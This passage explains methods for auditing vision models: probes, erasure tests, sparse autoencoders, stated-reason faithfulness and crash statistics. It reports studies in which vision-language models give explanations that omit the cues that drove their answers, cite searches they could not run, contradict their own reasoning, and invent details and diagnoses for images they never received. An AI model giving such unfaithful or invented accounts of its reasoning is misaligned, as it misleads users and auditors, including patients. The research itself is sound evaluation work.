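The camel explanation performs about as poorly as guessing, and the reversed one performs worse, so the test can separate a sensible explanation from a bad one. But the detailed explanation performs barely better than the single sentence about tumour and immune cells. GPT-4o may have described the tissue poorly, or the choice between high and low may have been too crude for the extra detail to help.

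An explanation could also name the wrong feature and still score well in this test. For example, it might name immune cells when the model uses another structure that usually appears next to them.

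## Measuring and removing information inside the network

Researchers who have a network's feature vectors can study what the network relies on without editing any image. They can measure which facts the vectors contain, remove a fact from them and see whether accuracy falls, or try to work out what the network's internal features represent.

### Probes

Researchers train a probe, usually a weighted sum like a network's last layer, on feature vectors from one group of people and test it on vectors from another group. Both eyes of one person have to be in the same group, or the probe could do well by recognising the person.

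Sharma probed six medical and general-purpose networks in this way. The probes distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.99 or higher on chest X-rays, but only 0.61 to 0.73 on photographs of the retina. Age was also easier to predict from the X-rays, where the probes accounted for 68% to 85% of its variation.

Probe results depend on the layer and the type of probe. In Dual-IFM, a network for retinal images, a probe could recover some age information from the middle layers but none from the last. A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can detect information that a weighted sum misses. But it may compute much of the answer itself, and the network's last layer might be unable to use the information the probe detects.

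### Erasing a fact from the feature vectors

Erasure goes a step further, by removing the fact and measuring the damage. The simplest method averages the feature vectors of older people and those of younger people, and subtracts one average from the other. The result points in the direction in which vectors tend to move with age. Scaled to length 1, call it d. The erased version of a vector x is then

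x′ = x − (x · d) d

where x · d, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far x lies along the age direction.

Suppose the vectors have two entries, and the average is (4, 3) for older eyes and (1, −1) for younger ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so d = (0.6, 0.8). For a photograph with the vector (2, 1), x · d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and erasure gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The same calculation moves both averages to the same vector, (1.12, −0.84).

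The researcher then trains a new disease classifier on the erased vectors and compares its AUC with the original classifier's. Studies of race in chest X-ray models have used the same idea. Because the classifier is new, it can make up for some of the loss by using other features correlated with age. The drop in AUC therefore measures how well a classifier can do without the erased information, and may understate how much the original classifier used it.

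The method also leaves behind some of the information it is meant to remove. After Sharma erased age and sex from RETFound's vectors, ordinary probes did no better than guessing. But a small neural network could still predict from the vectors whether a person was 60 or older, with an AUC of 0.715, compared with 0.722 before the erasure. A product whose final layers are more complicated than a weighted sum could still use age after the erasure.

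### Two reasons for the same loss

Erasing age may make a glaucoma classifier worse even if the classifier did not use age as a shortcut. Glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, so the disease may move the feature vector partly in the direction of age, which Sharma calls an overlap. Erasing age then removes some of the real signs of glaucoma.

The two explanations can produce exactly the same numbers. Suppose that patients' vectors differ from those of healthy people by (1, 0) on average, and individuals vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best classifier then has an AUC of 0.76. Erasing the age direction from the example above shrinks the average difference to (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8, and lowers the AUC to 0.71.

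In an overlap, glaucoma itself causes the whole difference of (1, 0). In a shortcut, glaucoma causes only (0.64, −0.48), and the remaining (0.36, 0.48) is there because the patients in this collection are older. Comparing patients with healthy people of the same age can separate the two cases. With an overlap, the difference is still (1, 0), and erasure still lowers the AUC by 0.05. With a shortcut, the difference is only (0.64, −0.48), so the AUC is 0.71 before and after erasure.

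### The matched test

Sharma's test applies this reasoning to real networks. It pairs each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and within two years of the same age, trains a disease classifier only on these pairs, erases the information about age and sex, and then trains the classifier again.

Deleting any two directions from a feature vector can reduce accuracy, whatever they represent. To control for this, the test also gives each person the age and sex of someone else chosen at random, then erases the meaningless directions that result. It repeats this 20 times with different pairings, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual pairing, and subtracts the average loss in accuracy from the loss caused by erasing the real age and sex directions. The difference is the excess loss.

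The audit covered 12 pairs of a network and a diagnosis, with three networks for each row of the table. Losses are in AUC, and a negative number means that erasing the real age and sex lowered AUC less than erasing shuffled values did.

| Diagnosis and collection | Loss, all patients | Excess loss, matched on age | Excess loss, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.032 to 0.090 | −0.017 to −0.003 | Not tested |
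| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.008 to 0.022 | −0.001 to 0.008 | Within 0.001 of zero |
| Enlarged heart, NIH X-rays | 0.016 to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | Within 0.001 of zero |
| Fluid around the lungs, NIH X-rays | 0.013 to 0.022 | Within 0.001 of zero | Within 0.001 of zero |

Erasure lowered the AUC in all 12 cases. After matching on age alone, four cases still showed a small drop in nearly every pairing, which looked like a biological overlap. The drop disappeared when the pairs were also matched on sex, so Sharma attributes it to a shortcut through sex. An auditor who had recorded only age would have mistaken these four shortcuts for biological overlap.

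The classifiers did not depend on shortcuts alone. They still had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80 on the matched eyes in PAPILA, where age and sex were useless for predicting glaucoma.

The amount of age information a network encoded did not reliably predict how much a classifier used it. On PAPILA, a probe explained 65% of the variation in age from RETFound's vectors and 34% from those of DINOv2, a network trained on everyday images. Yet erasing age information reduced performance more with DINOv2 (by 0.090, compared with 0.057 with RETFound). On ODIR-5K, where age is only weakly linked to glaucoma, DINOv2 had the smallest drop. The reliance on age seems to come largely from the dataset used to train the final classifier, so a hospital that trains its own classifier on the same frozen network would need its own audit.

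### Checking the test with planted answers

A test that finds no overlap is informative only if it would have detected one that existed. Sharma therefore changed the data in ways that made the correct result known in advance. Choosing younger healthy people for comparison widened the age gap in ODIR-5K from 5.3 to 9.3 years. The ordinary loss for RETFound nearly doubled, from 0.030 to 0.058, but the excess loss after age matching stayed at about 0.005, as it should when matching removes the effect of the added age gap.

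Sharma created an artificial overlap by shifting the feature vectors of sick patients along the age direction, regardless of their real age. With a shift of half a standard deviation, the excess loss was 0.024 for enlarged hearts and 0.007 for glaucoma in ODIR-5K. With a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, it was 0.010 and 0.004.

The test also falsely detected an overlap in three of six tries with DINOv2 when Sharma planted a strong age shortcut and no overlap, with excess losses of up to 0.005. Sharma takes 0.005 as the smallest excess the test can resolve, and none of the real results reached it after full matching.

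The verdict of "shortcut" is more convincing for the X-rays than for the eye images. In ODIR-5K, a planted overlap of a quarter of a standard deviation would have been too small to count, and the test completely missed a second kind of planted overlap, spread over several related directions. PAPILA yielded only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well, and DINOv2's result there ranged from an excess loss of 0.007 to a gain of 0.023, depending on how people were paired. The test also does not match people by hospital or camera.

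Cataract is a useful comparison because it is closely tied to age. The networks detected it almost as well among people of the same age, with AUCs of about 0.96, and Sharma presents it as a disease without a shortcut. But erasure lowered the AUC by about 0.01 before matching and had no measurable effect after it, a pattern that elsewhere in the study counts as a sign of a shortcut. If there is a shortcut here, it has little effect on detection.

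### What scores alone reveal

Outsiders who can't get the feature vectors can run a weaker version of the audit. They can check whether scores rise with age among healthy people, and compare the AUC for everyone with the AUC for age-matched pairs. A much lower AUC for the matched pairs means much of the accuracy came from age differences between patients.

The classifiers in the main audit used frozen networks, but a clinic's product would normally adjust the network to its task. Sharma retrained the last four of RETFound's 24 blocks of layers, three times on each collection. On PAPILA the AUC barely changed, from 0.826 to between 0.827 and 0.837. But the same checks showed that the correlation between score and age among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, and that the drop after matching grew from 0.04 to about 0.10.

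On ODIR-5K, the same retraining raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.91, and nearly all of the gain remained among matched eyes. ODIR-5K is 16 times larger and has a smaller age gap, but the experiment cannot show which of these made the difference.

Scores can show that a model's answers follow age, but not why. If ageing eyes look a little like eyes with glaucoma, healthy people's scores will rise with age even if the model uses no shortcut. In PAPILA, the ten healthy eyes with the highest glaucoma scores belonged to people aged 68 on average, and the ten with the lowest to people aged 53. An ophthalmologist who did not know the scores estimated the size of the hollow in the optic disc, which widens in glaucoma, and found it similar in both groups. But she rated five of eight high-scoring photographs as fair or poor in quality, compared with none of nine low-scoring ones, so the classifier may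 have been responding partly to haze or blur.

### Early work on neurons and circuits

Probes and erasure work only for facts that somebody has thought of and recorded. Other researchers start from the network and study what its parts do. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom in*, proposed that neural networks contain meaningful features, that the weights connect these into "circuits" people can understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

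The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an early network for naming objects in photographs. *Curve Detectors* describes ten of its neurons that each respond to curves of a particular orientation, whatever their brightness, texture or colour. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used the network's weights to work out how it detects curves, then rebuilt the procedure by hand in a new network. Their explanation is unusually complete, but it covers an early step and not how the network identifies a beagle in a photograph.

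Later layers were harder to interpret. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks use the same neurons for unrelated features when they have more features to represent than neurons, which they call superposition. If so, a list of what a single neuron responds to will make little sense.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata withdrew that reading of InceptionV1 and instead blamed faults in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. The cat-and-car neuron apparently responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). After he trained the network with newer design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

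Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Even if it is right about InceptionV1, knowing what each neuron responds to does not yet explain how the neurons combine to produce an answer. The finding also concerns an improved network, so it is less useful for a product that already runs on an older design.

### Sparse autoencoders

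If neurons do mix several features, a second network may be able to separate them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each feature vector x as a long list h in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

h = keepₖ(Ax + b), x̂ = Ch + c

Here keepₖ sets all but the k largest entries to zero. Training adjusts A, b, C and c to make the rebuilt vector x̂ as close as possible to x. Because only a few entries can be active at once, training favors entries that each stand for something common in images, such as fur or a wheel. Researchers then name an entry by looking at the images that activate it most strongly.

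Sharma trained sparse autoencoders on small patches of retinal photographs, with 8,192 entries of which 48 could be active at once. For RETFound, an ophthalmologist looked at 19 entries linked to age or disease and judged 13 clinically meaningful. Most of the others responded to the image's border or quality. Some entries were linked to both age and glaucoma. The entry most closely linked to age in ODIR-5K was also among the best predictors of glaucoma in PAPILA, where the glaucoma patients are older than the healthy people.

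Removing entries linked to age or sex was a poor way to correct the classifiers. A probe could still detect sex almost as well as before, and the removal lowered AUC for one disease by up to 0.06.

### How much of the network an autoencoder captures

Researchers usually report how much of the variation in feature vectors the rebuilt vectors reproduce. The share was 90% to 98% in Sharma's three retinal networks. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports at most 81% for a small version of DINOv2.

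These percentages can mislead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a vision model in which one direction accounts for 96.2% of all variation because a few vectors are enormous. The autoencoder missed only 1.3% of the total variation, but nearly all of that error fell on the other 3.8%, because the dominant direction is easy to rebuild. It therefore missed about a third of the part that presumably holds most of the information about the image. In a version of the model without such extreme vectors, it missed 43% of the total.

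The researchers also trained the autoencoder three times with different random seeds, and only about 29% of the features had a close match in another run. A feature found in one run but not another may still correspond to something in the network, but it is hard to argue that it belongs on a definitive list of the network's features. Autoencoders can even produce neat-looking features from networks with random weights, a problem some heat maps share.

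A better test of behaviour than the share of variation is to put the rebuilt numbers back into the network and see whether it still works. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) does this with a related method on CLIP, whose image network keeps one summary vector for the whole picture and one vector for each patch. Sparse replacements for the summary vector left accuracy nearly unchanged and occasionally improved it slightly. When the researchers replaced the patch vectors, accuracy depended heavily on which layers they replaced.

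### Named concepts from Saarbrücken

The most developed system of this kind for images comes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, Germany. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 concepts on CLIP's vectors for patches of an image. The system identifies concepts separately for each patch, with about 12 active in each, so it can show where in the image it found them.

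The training makes the first concepts in the list account for as much as possible, so they become broad, and later ones fill in detail. If one concept is nearly always active wherever another is, the program treats the first as the parent of the second, as with "turtle" and "turtle shell". CLIP can also turn words into vectors, so the program names each concept with the word whose vector is closest to it, taking the concept's parents into account.

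The team then trained simple classifiers on the concepts and compared them with classifiers trained on CLIP's ordinary features. It also used the concepts for segmentation, which means labelling the regions of a picture.

| Task | Ordinary features | Named concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects (ImageNet), accuracy | 80.2% | 78.9% |
| Naming scenes (Places365), accuracy | 55.1% | 55.4% |
| Labelling regions, average overlap with the right regions | 41.4% | 41.3% |

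By this measure, the concepts account for nearly all of the performance. The score for each answer is a weighted sum of concepts, which shows exactly how much "rock" or "water" added to the score for "swimming hole". The team could also change the system's output by removing a concept. When they removed "cake", for example, a caption mentioned only the drink.

But the explanation applies only to the new classifier. The original one, trained on ordinary features, may reach similar accuracy in a different way, so the method is useful for building a more readable system, not for auditing an existing one. The explanation also depends on the quality of the concepts. People judged about 1,000 of them by the images that activated each most strongly, and rated more than half as mostly or completely consistent. Many were less consistent, and the strongest examples do not show what a concept responds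 to weakly. The team says the concept names need improvement.

The institute's press release, *When AI reveals what it sees* (idw, 2026), uses the diagnosis of a malignant mole to explain why such a system is needed. The published comparisons use photographs of everyday things that people already have words for. A word list is less likely to contain a name for whatever distinguishes a man's retina from a woman's.

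### Experiments run by AI agents

Networks have too many features for people to study one at a time, so researchers have begun to hand the work to AI agents. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents write short descriptions of what neurons in a language model do. They then tested whether each description could be used to predict when the neuron would fire and to write new text that made it fire. Schirris and colleagues tried to refute explanations of a cancer model in a similar way, but on a much smaller scale.

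A correct description of what activates a neuron can still leave out how the neuron affects the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron that pushes a language model towards the word "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automatic description of when the neuron fires did not include the name. They also examined what neurons contribute to the output, and found that a neuron added two unrelated ideas at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

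Readable neurons would make an agent's work easier, but each answer may depend on a great many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models must keep active at each step to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. If large vision models behave similarly, an agent could describe every neuron correctly and still give the engineer an explanation thousands of items long.

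## Asking a vision-language model for its reasons

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so users can ask it why it gave an answer. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. These reasons are in ordinary words, unlike the entries of a feature vector. The network produces them the same way it produces the answer, by calculating one likely piece of text after another. This process does not guarantee that the reasons describe the model's strategy. Researchers call stated reasons "faithful" if they name what the answer depended on.

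Photo geolocation, or working out where a photo was taken, is a good task for testing whether a model's stated reasons are the ones behind its answer. The correct location is usually on record, anyone can check whether a road sign cited in the explanation is in the photo, and researchers can paint out the sign to see whether the answer changes.

### How models place a photograph

Dedicated geolocation programs learn from large collections of photographs with known locations. Some divide the Earth into cells and pick the most likely one, and others find the most similar photograph in the collection and copy its location. A general vision-language model does not need such a collection. In *From Pixels to Places*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) prompted ten of these models to look for landmarks, lettering, cultural signs such as architecture, and the layout of roads and plants. They then had the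 models give an address, coordinates and a confidence score from 1 to 5.

*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven methods on 5,000 street-level photographs. The dedicated programs did best at first, but 98% of the photographs in the full test set came from people who had also supplied reference photographs, so a program could match the photographer's camera or habits instead of the place. The ranking changed when the team removed this overlap.

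| Method | Right country, usual references | Right country, no shared photographers |
|---|---|---|
| PLONK (dedicated) | 73.6% | 46.9% |
| GeoRanker (dedicated) | 70.8% | 47.8% |
| Copying the most similar photograph's location | 70.7% | 42.4% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (general) | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol (general) | 57.9% | 57.9% |

Removing the same number of random photographs made almost no difference, so the smaller collection was not the cause. Exact locations are much harder to identify than countries. On 4,536 photographs from Flickr, Gemini-3.8-Flash came within a kilometre of the correct location for 24.3% and GPT-6.1-Sol for 17.2%.

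The Los Angeles police and the Miami-Dade sheriff already use one such tool, Raven (formerly called GeoSpy), according to TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026). Raven can identify the Airbnb or Zillow property where a photo was taken, according to Cox (2026) in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses*. Postma and Ramalho of the investigative group Bellingcat tested Anthropic's claim that its models were approaching "superhuman" geolocation in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (2026). They found big improvements but concluded that people remain essential.

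### Comparing a model's reasons with an expert's

In the game GeoGuessr, players work out where a street scene is. For *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), three of the game's best players, including the 2025 world champion, wrote down the reasons for their answers on 500 scenes. A language model then scored other reasons from 0 to 100 on how well they matched the experts', with deductions for missing or unsupported points.

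| Source of the reasons | Right country | Agreement with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 90% to 97% | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 42 |
| Llama 3.2 (11 billion weights) | 58% | 24 |
| A language model told the place but not shown the image | – | 18 |

Llama's reasons were only slightly better than reasons made up without the image. The larger models did better but often seemed to pick a country first and justify it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a Czech road in Germany because of a white roadside post. It correctly placed another scene in Ukraine, but its reasons included a Google Maps search that it could not have run, because it had no access to tools.

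The score does not prove whether a model's reasons are faithful. A model may score low because it relied on a real clue that the expert left out, and the experts agreed only partly. It could also score high by learning to write what experts usually write. The same problem affects *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which describes a system that draws on a library of written geographical rules. The system's reasons match the experts' better than those of earlier systems, but that does not show that its answers depend on those reasons.

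### Hiding the clue a model names

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GeoCloak*, changed the clues in photographs to make them harder to locate and so protect people's privacy. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 listed the location clues in each of 172 pictures like those on social media and estimated how relevant each clue was. The researchers then picked one clue and altered it in several ways.

| Change to the photograph | o3 names the right city |
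|---|---|
| None | 28.6% |
| White patch over the clue | 25.4% |
| Clue removed and the gap filled in | 22.1% |
| Clue replaced with another | 15.4% |
| Misleading clue added | 13.2% |

With the clue covered, o3 got only about six fewer photographs right. It may not have used the clue, or the rest of the picture may have been enough. In one example, a model recognised a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, and cited the Tiffany and Gucci shops. It gave the same answer after the researchers removed the Tiffany shopfront. When they added a plaque naming José Martí, the Cuban writer, it changed its answer to Coral Gables, Florida. That change shows that the model uses lettering of this kind, but not that it had used the shopfront.

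If either of two clues is enough, hiding only one changes nothing, and both must be hidden to show that the model depends on them. The small effect is also harder to interpret because the method of choosing clues gave a weight of 0.8 to small size and only 0.2 to o3's estimate of relevance. The chosen clue was therefore not always the one o3 had rated most important.

The clues' ranking bore some relation to their effect on o3's guesses, however. In another test, the team made three edits for each photograph and kept the one that moved o3's guess furthest. Accuracy fell to 9.4% when the edits targeted the top-ranked clue, 16.3% for a random clue from the list and 20.6% for the lowest-ranked one. Models also use lettering, which their reasons often cite. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) reports that hiding the text in 120 Korean photographs made all seven models tested less accurate, especially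 at placing a picture within 100 metres or one kilometre.

### Planting a cue and reading the reasons

A more direct test of faithfulness is to plant a cue that changes the answer and see whether the stated reasons mention it. Researchers first did this with text. One text study, *Lie to Me* (2026), uses hints such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, extended the method to images and tested 12 vision-language models.

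The test had 100 questions about which of two marked objects is closer to the camera. Each question had two versions, one with a cue pointing to the right answer and one with the same cue pointing to the wrong answer. The cue was either in the text, such as a hint or an asterisk, or in the picture, such as a thicker box around one object. If a model was right in the first version and wrong in the second, the cue had probably made the difference. GPT-4.1 then read the model's stated reasons and recorded whether they relied on the cue, dismissed it or left it out. For example, if 20 answers changed in this way and the reasons for five of them gave the cue as a factor, the reasons were faithful to the cue in 25% of cases.

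Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5, mentioned the cues in their reasons far more often than the other models, which almost never did, however strongly a cue affected them. But even the models trained this way mentioned cues in the picture less often than cues in the text, and they almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or whether an object was on the left or right.

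The team also tested cues that occur naturally. Models tend to classify a bird photographed over water as a water bird, and every model's explanations fairly often gave the background as a reason. When the models judged whether celebrities had blond hair, the person's gender affected the answers. Many of the explanations mentioned gender, but none gave it as a reason. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that explanations disclose a cue when relying on it sounds reasonable. If so, stated reasons are least useful for finding the cues that most concern auditors.

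These models date from 2025 or earlier, and o4-mini's makers released only a summary of its reasoning, so the test may have missed some disclosures. But newer studies report similar problems. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) reports that vision-language models, unlike people, don't follow the rules they state for their own judgements. For *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026), researchers planted a false statement in the models' own reasoning, and the models rarely questioned it. In 12.0% and 8.1% of cases, two of the models gave a final answer that differed from the one their reasoning had reached, so the written reasoning cannot explain those answers.

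### Answering without an image

Models can even give reasons that refer to an image they were not given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions about pictures to models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 without supplying the pictures. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time.

The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images it had not been given, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. The model named diseases more often than it gave a normal result or no diagnosis, and heart attacks and melanomas were among the common answers. If an upload fails, a patient could therefore receive a detailed and alarming report with no sign that the image was missing.

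Without images, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six standard tests of image understanding. These percentages include answers that were right by chance. On MMMU-Pro, a test of academic questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 got 76.0% right with the images and 47.9% without them, which is 63% of its usual accuracy. Random guessing would get 25% right, so the model kept 45% of its advantage over chance, (47.9 − 25)/(76.0 − 25).

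Asadi and colleagues then trained a small language model, which could not process images, on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray test. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading image models and scored more than 10% above the average radiologist. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. These explanations described X-rays the model had never received, so they could not be accurate accounts of how it reached its answers.

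Researchers can measure how much a model relies on an image by swapping it for one that should reverse the answer. A model that ignores the image would repeat all its originally correct answers, while one that depends entirely on it would repeat none. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Four systems repeated about half of their originally correct answers, and another answered "yes" whatever the X-ray showed. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports a similar test with everyday pictures, in which the object asked about was replaced with a different one. Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, although the correct answer was always "no". The researchers do not claim that models never use images.

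### From a suspected shortcut to a confirmed one

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts that models use instead of the image to answer multiple-choice medical questions. They sorted the evidence for a shortcut into ordered levels.

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Screened candidate | A rule or a model flags a suspicious cue, such as a correct option that is longer than the others |
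| Ablation-supported | Models can still answer when part of the input is missing |
| Repair-supported | Removing the cue, with the medical content unchanged, alters the models' behaviour |
| Expert-validated | Experts judge that the edited question is medically valid and the shortcut weaker |

At the second level, 13 versions of openly available models averaged 62.6% with the full question, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options.

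At the third level, the team edited the answer options of 306 questions in which the correct option stood out by its length or detail. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. Models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched ones 2.9 points less often. If the edits had only made the questions harder, the errors should have spread over all the wrong options. At the top level, reviewers found 142 of 150 sampled edits to answer options medically valid. This confirms that the comparison was fair, but the evidence that models used the cue comes from the third level.

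The researchers also erased arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 medical images. Some models had often mentioned these marks in their reasons but lost little accuracy without them. Others lost more than three points. A model's stated reasons can therefore be unfaithful by leaving out a cue that affected the answer or by citing one that did not.

Wang and colleagues assembled 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts. Models scored 5.2% on them without the image and 26.6% with the full question. The 5.2% is well below what guessing would give, probably because the selection favoured questions that models get wrong without the image, so it doesn't show how well models do in general when the image is missing.

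### Using stated reasons in an audit

The best argument for stated reasons is that people can check them. Talreja and colleagues point out that even a beginner can look for the lane markings that an explanation cites. This check takes little time, requires no access to the model's weights and exposes invented evidence. Sometimes it also confirms the model's answer. If a photograph shows a legible street sign and the street matches a map, the location is right whether or not the model used the sign. A diagnosis is harder to confirm this way, because a cited shadow on the lung may be real but have several possible causes.

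An auditor can also use stated reasons to spot that something is wrong. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models influenced by a misleading cue sometimes reasoned correctly towards one answer and then abruptly gave the other. This happened less often when the cue was in the picture, so the absence of such a switch is only weak evidence that the model wasn't misled.

An auditor has to experiment to find out whether a model's answer depends on its stated reason. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method that takes each phrase of a model's medical report, finds the region of the image it seems to refer to, alters that region and asks the model again. If the report still mentions fluid at the base of the left lung after the auditor hides that area, the statement probably depends on something else. If the statement disappears, it depends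 on that region, but the diagnosis may not depend on the statement. Explanations of a driverless car's decisions need the same kind of check.

A model's stated reasons cannot rule out that it also used something else. If a skin-cancer model's explanations never mention skin tone, the auditor still has to vary skin tone and see whether the diagnosis changes, because the models that judged hair colour used gender without ever giving it as a reason. The stated reasons can suggest which experiments to run first, but testing only the cues they mention would have missed the thickness of the boxes.

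## Testing a system whose strategy stays unknown

A vision model's strategy may remain largely unknown even after people have examined heat maps, edited images, probes and the model's stated reasons. They can still count how often the model is wrong. How much confidence a good record justifies depends mainly on the number of trials and how closely they resemble future cases.

### What a run without failures proves

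Suppose a model reads 1,000 X-rays and gets every one right. Its true failure rate is probably not zero, because a model that fails once in 2,000 cases would often pass the same test. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. By convention, statisticians look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

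e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3.0 and p ≈ 3/n

If a system reads n X-rays without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 1,000 X-rays the bound is 0.3%, and lowering it to one in a million would take three million X-rays without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

The trials have to be independent and drawn from the conditions in which people will use the model. A thousand X-rays of ten patients count as far fewer than a thousand independent trials. If a model relies on a hospital's own markers, a thousand X-rays from that hospital give a valid bound on its error rate only for that hospital.

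### How many miles are enough

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher than this. By the rule above, they would have to travel 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

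If nobody died over that distance, the test would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. To show that they are better, testers would have to record enough deaths to compare the two death rates. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event, to show a rate no worse | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
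|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

At the improved rate, about 99 people would die over the 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot establish a car's safety before it goes on sale.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post on a mailing list about system safety, objects that this reasoning ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the miles only have to add to the confidence they already have. But the post also says that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a safe run depends heavily on confidence before it. This is a particular problem for a system whose strategy is unknown, because its makers cannot get much of that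 earlier confidence by inspecting how it decides and have to get it from other tests, such as simulations.

### What the mileage now shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance the 2016 calculation requires if there are no deaths. But in September 2025, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned into a parking lot. The rider was thrown in front of another vehicle and died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). The calculation counts deaths regardless of fault, and one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical test of deaths.

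The evidence on less severe outcomes is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The crash counts below are calculated from the reductions it published.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |

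Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it has had none in either city. In Los Angeles it has driven 67.1 million miles, so the upper bound on its rate is 3/67.1, or 0.04 crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it has driven only 8.6 million miles, so the upper bound is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Waymo's cars could therefore still be worse than human drivers in Atlanta.

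Waymo has published its method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. In another peer-reviewed study, led by the insurer Swiss Re and covering 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer insurance claims for property damage than human drivers and no claims for injuries.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison of driverless cars and human drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. Driverless-car companies have to send crash reports to the federal government, and they reported even scrapes, whereas people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash in the companies' reports and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which is partly a matter of judgement.

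By this standard, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. They had 81% fewer crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure. But IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports large differences between cities. The crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

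The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the comparison leaves out freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, and that Waymo's cars often drive empty, which lowers the number of people who can be hurt. The empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off fell by as much as injuries did.

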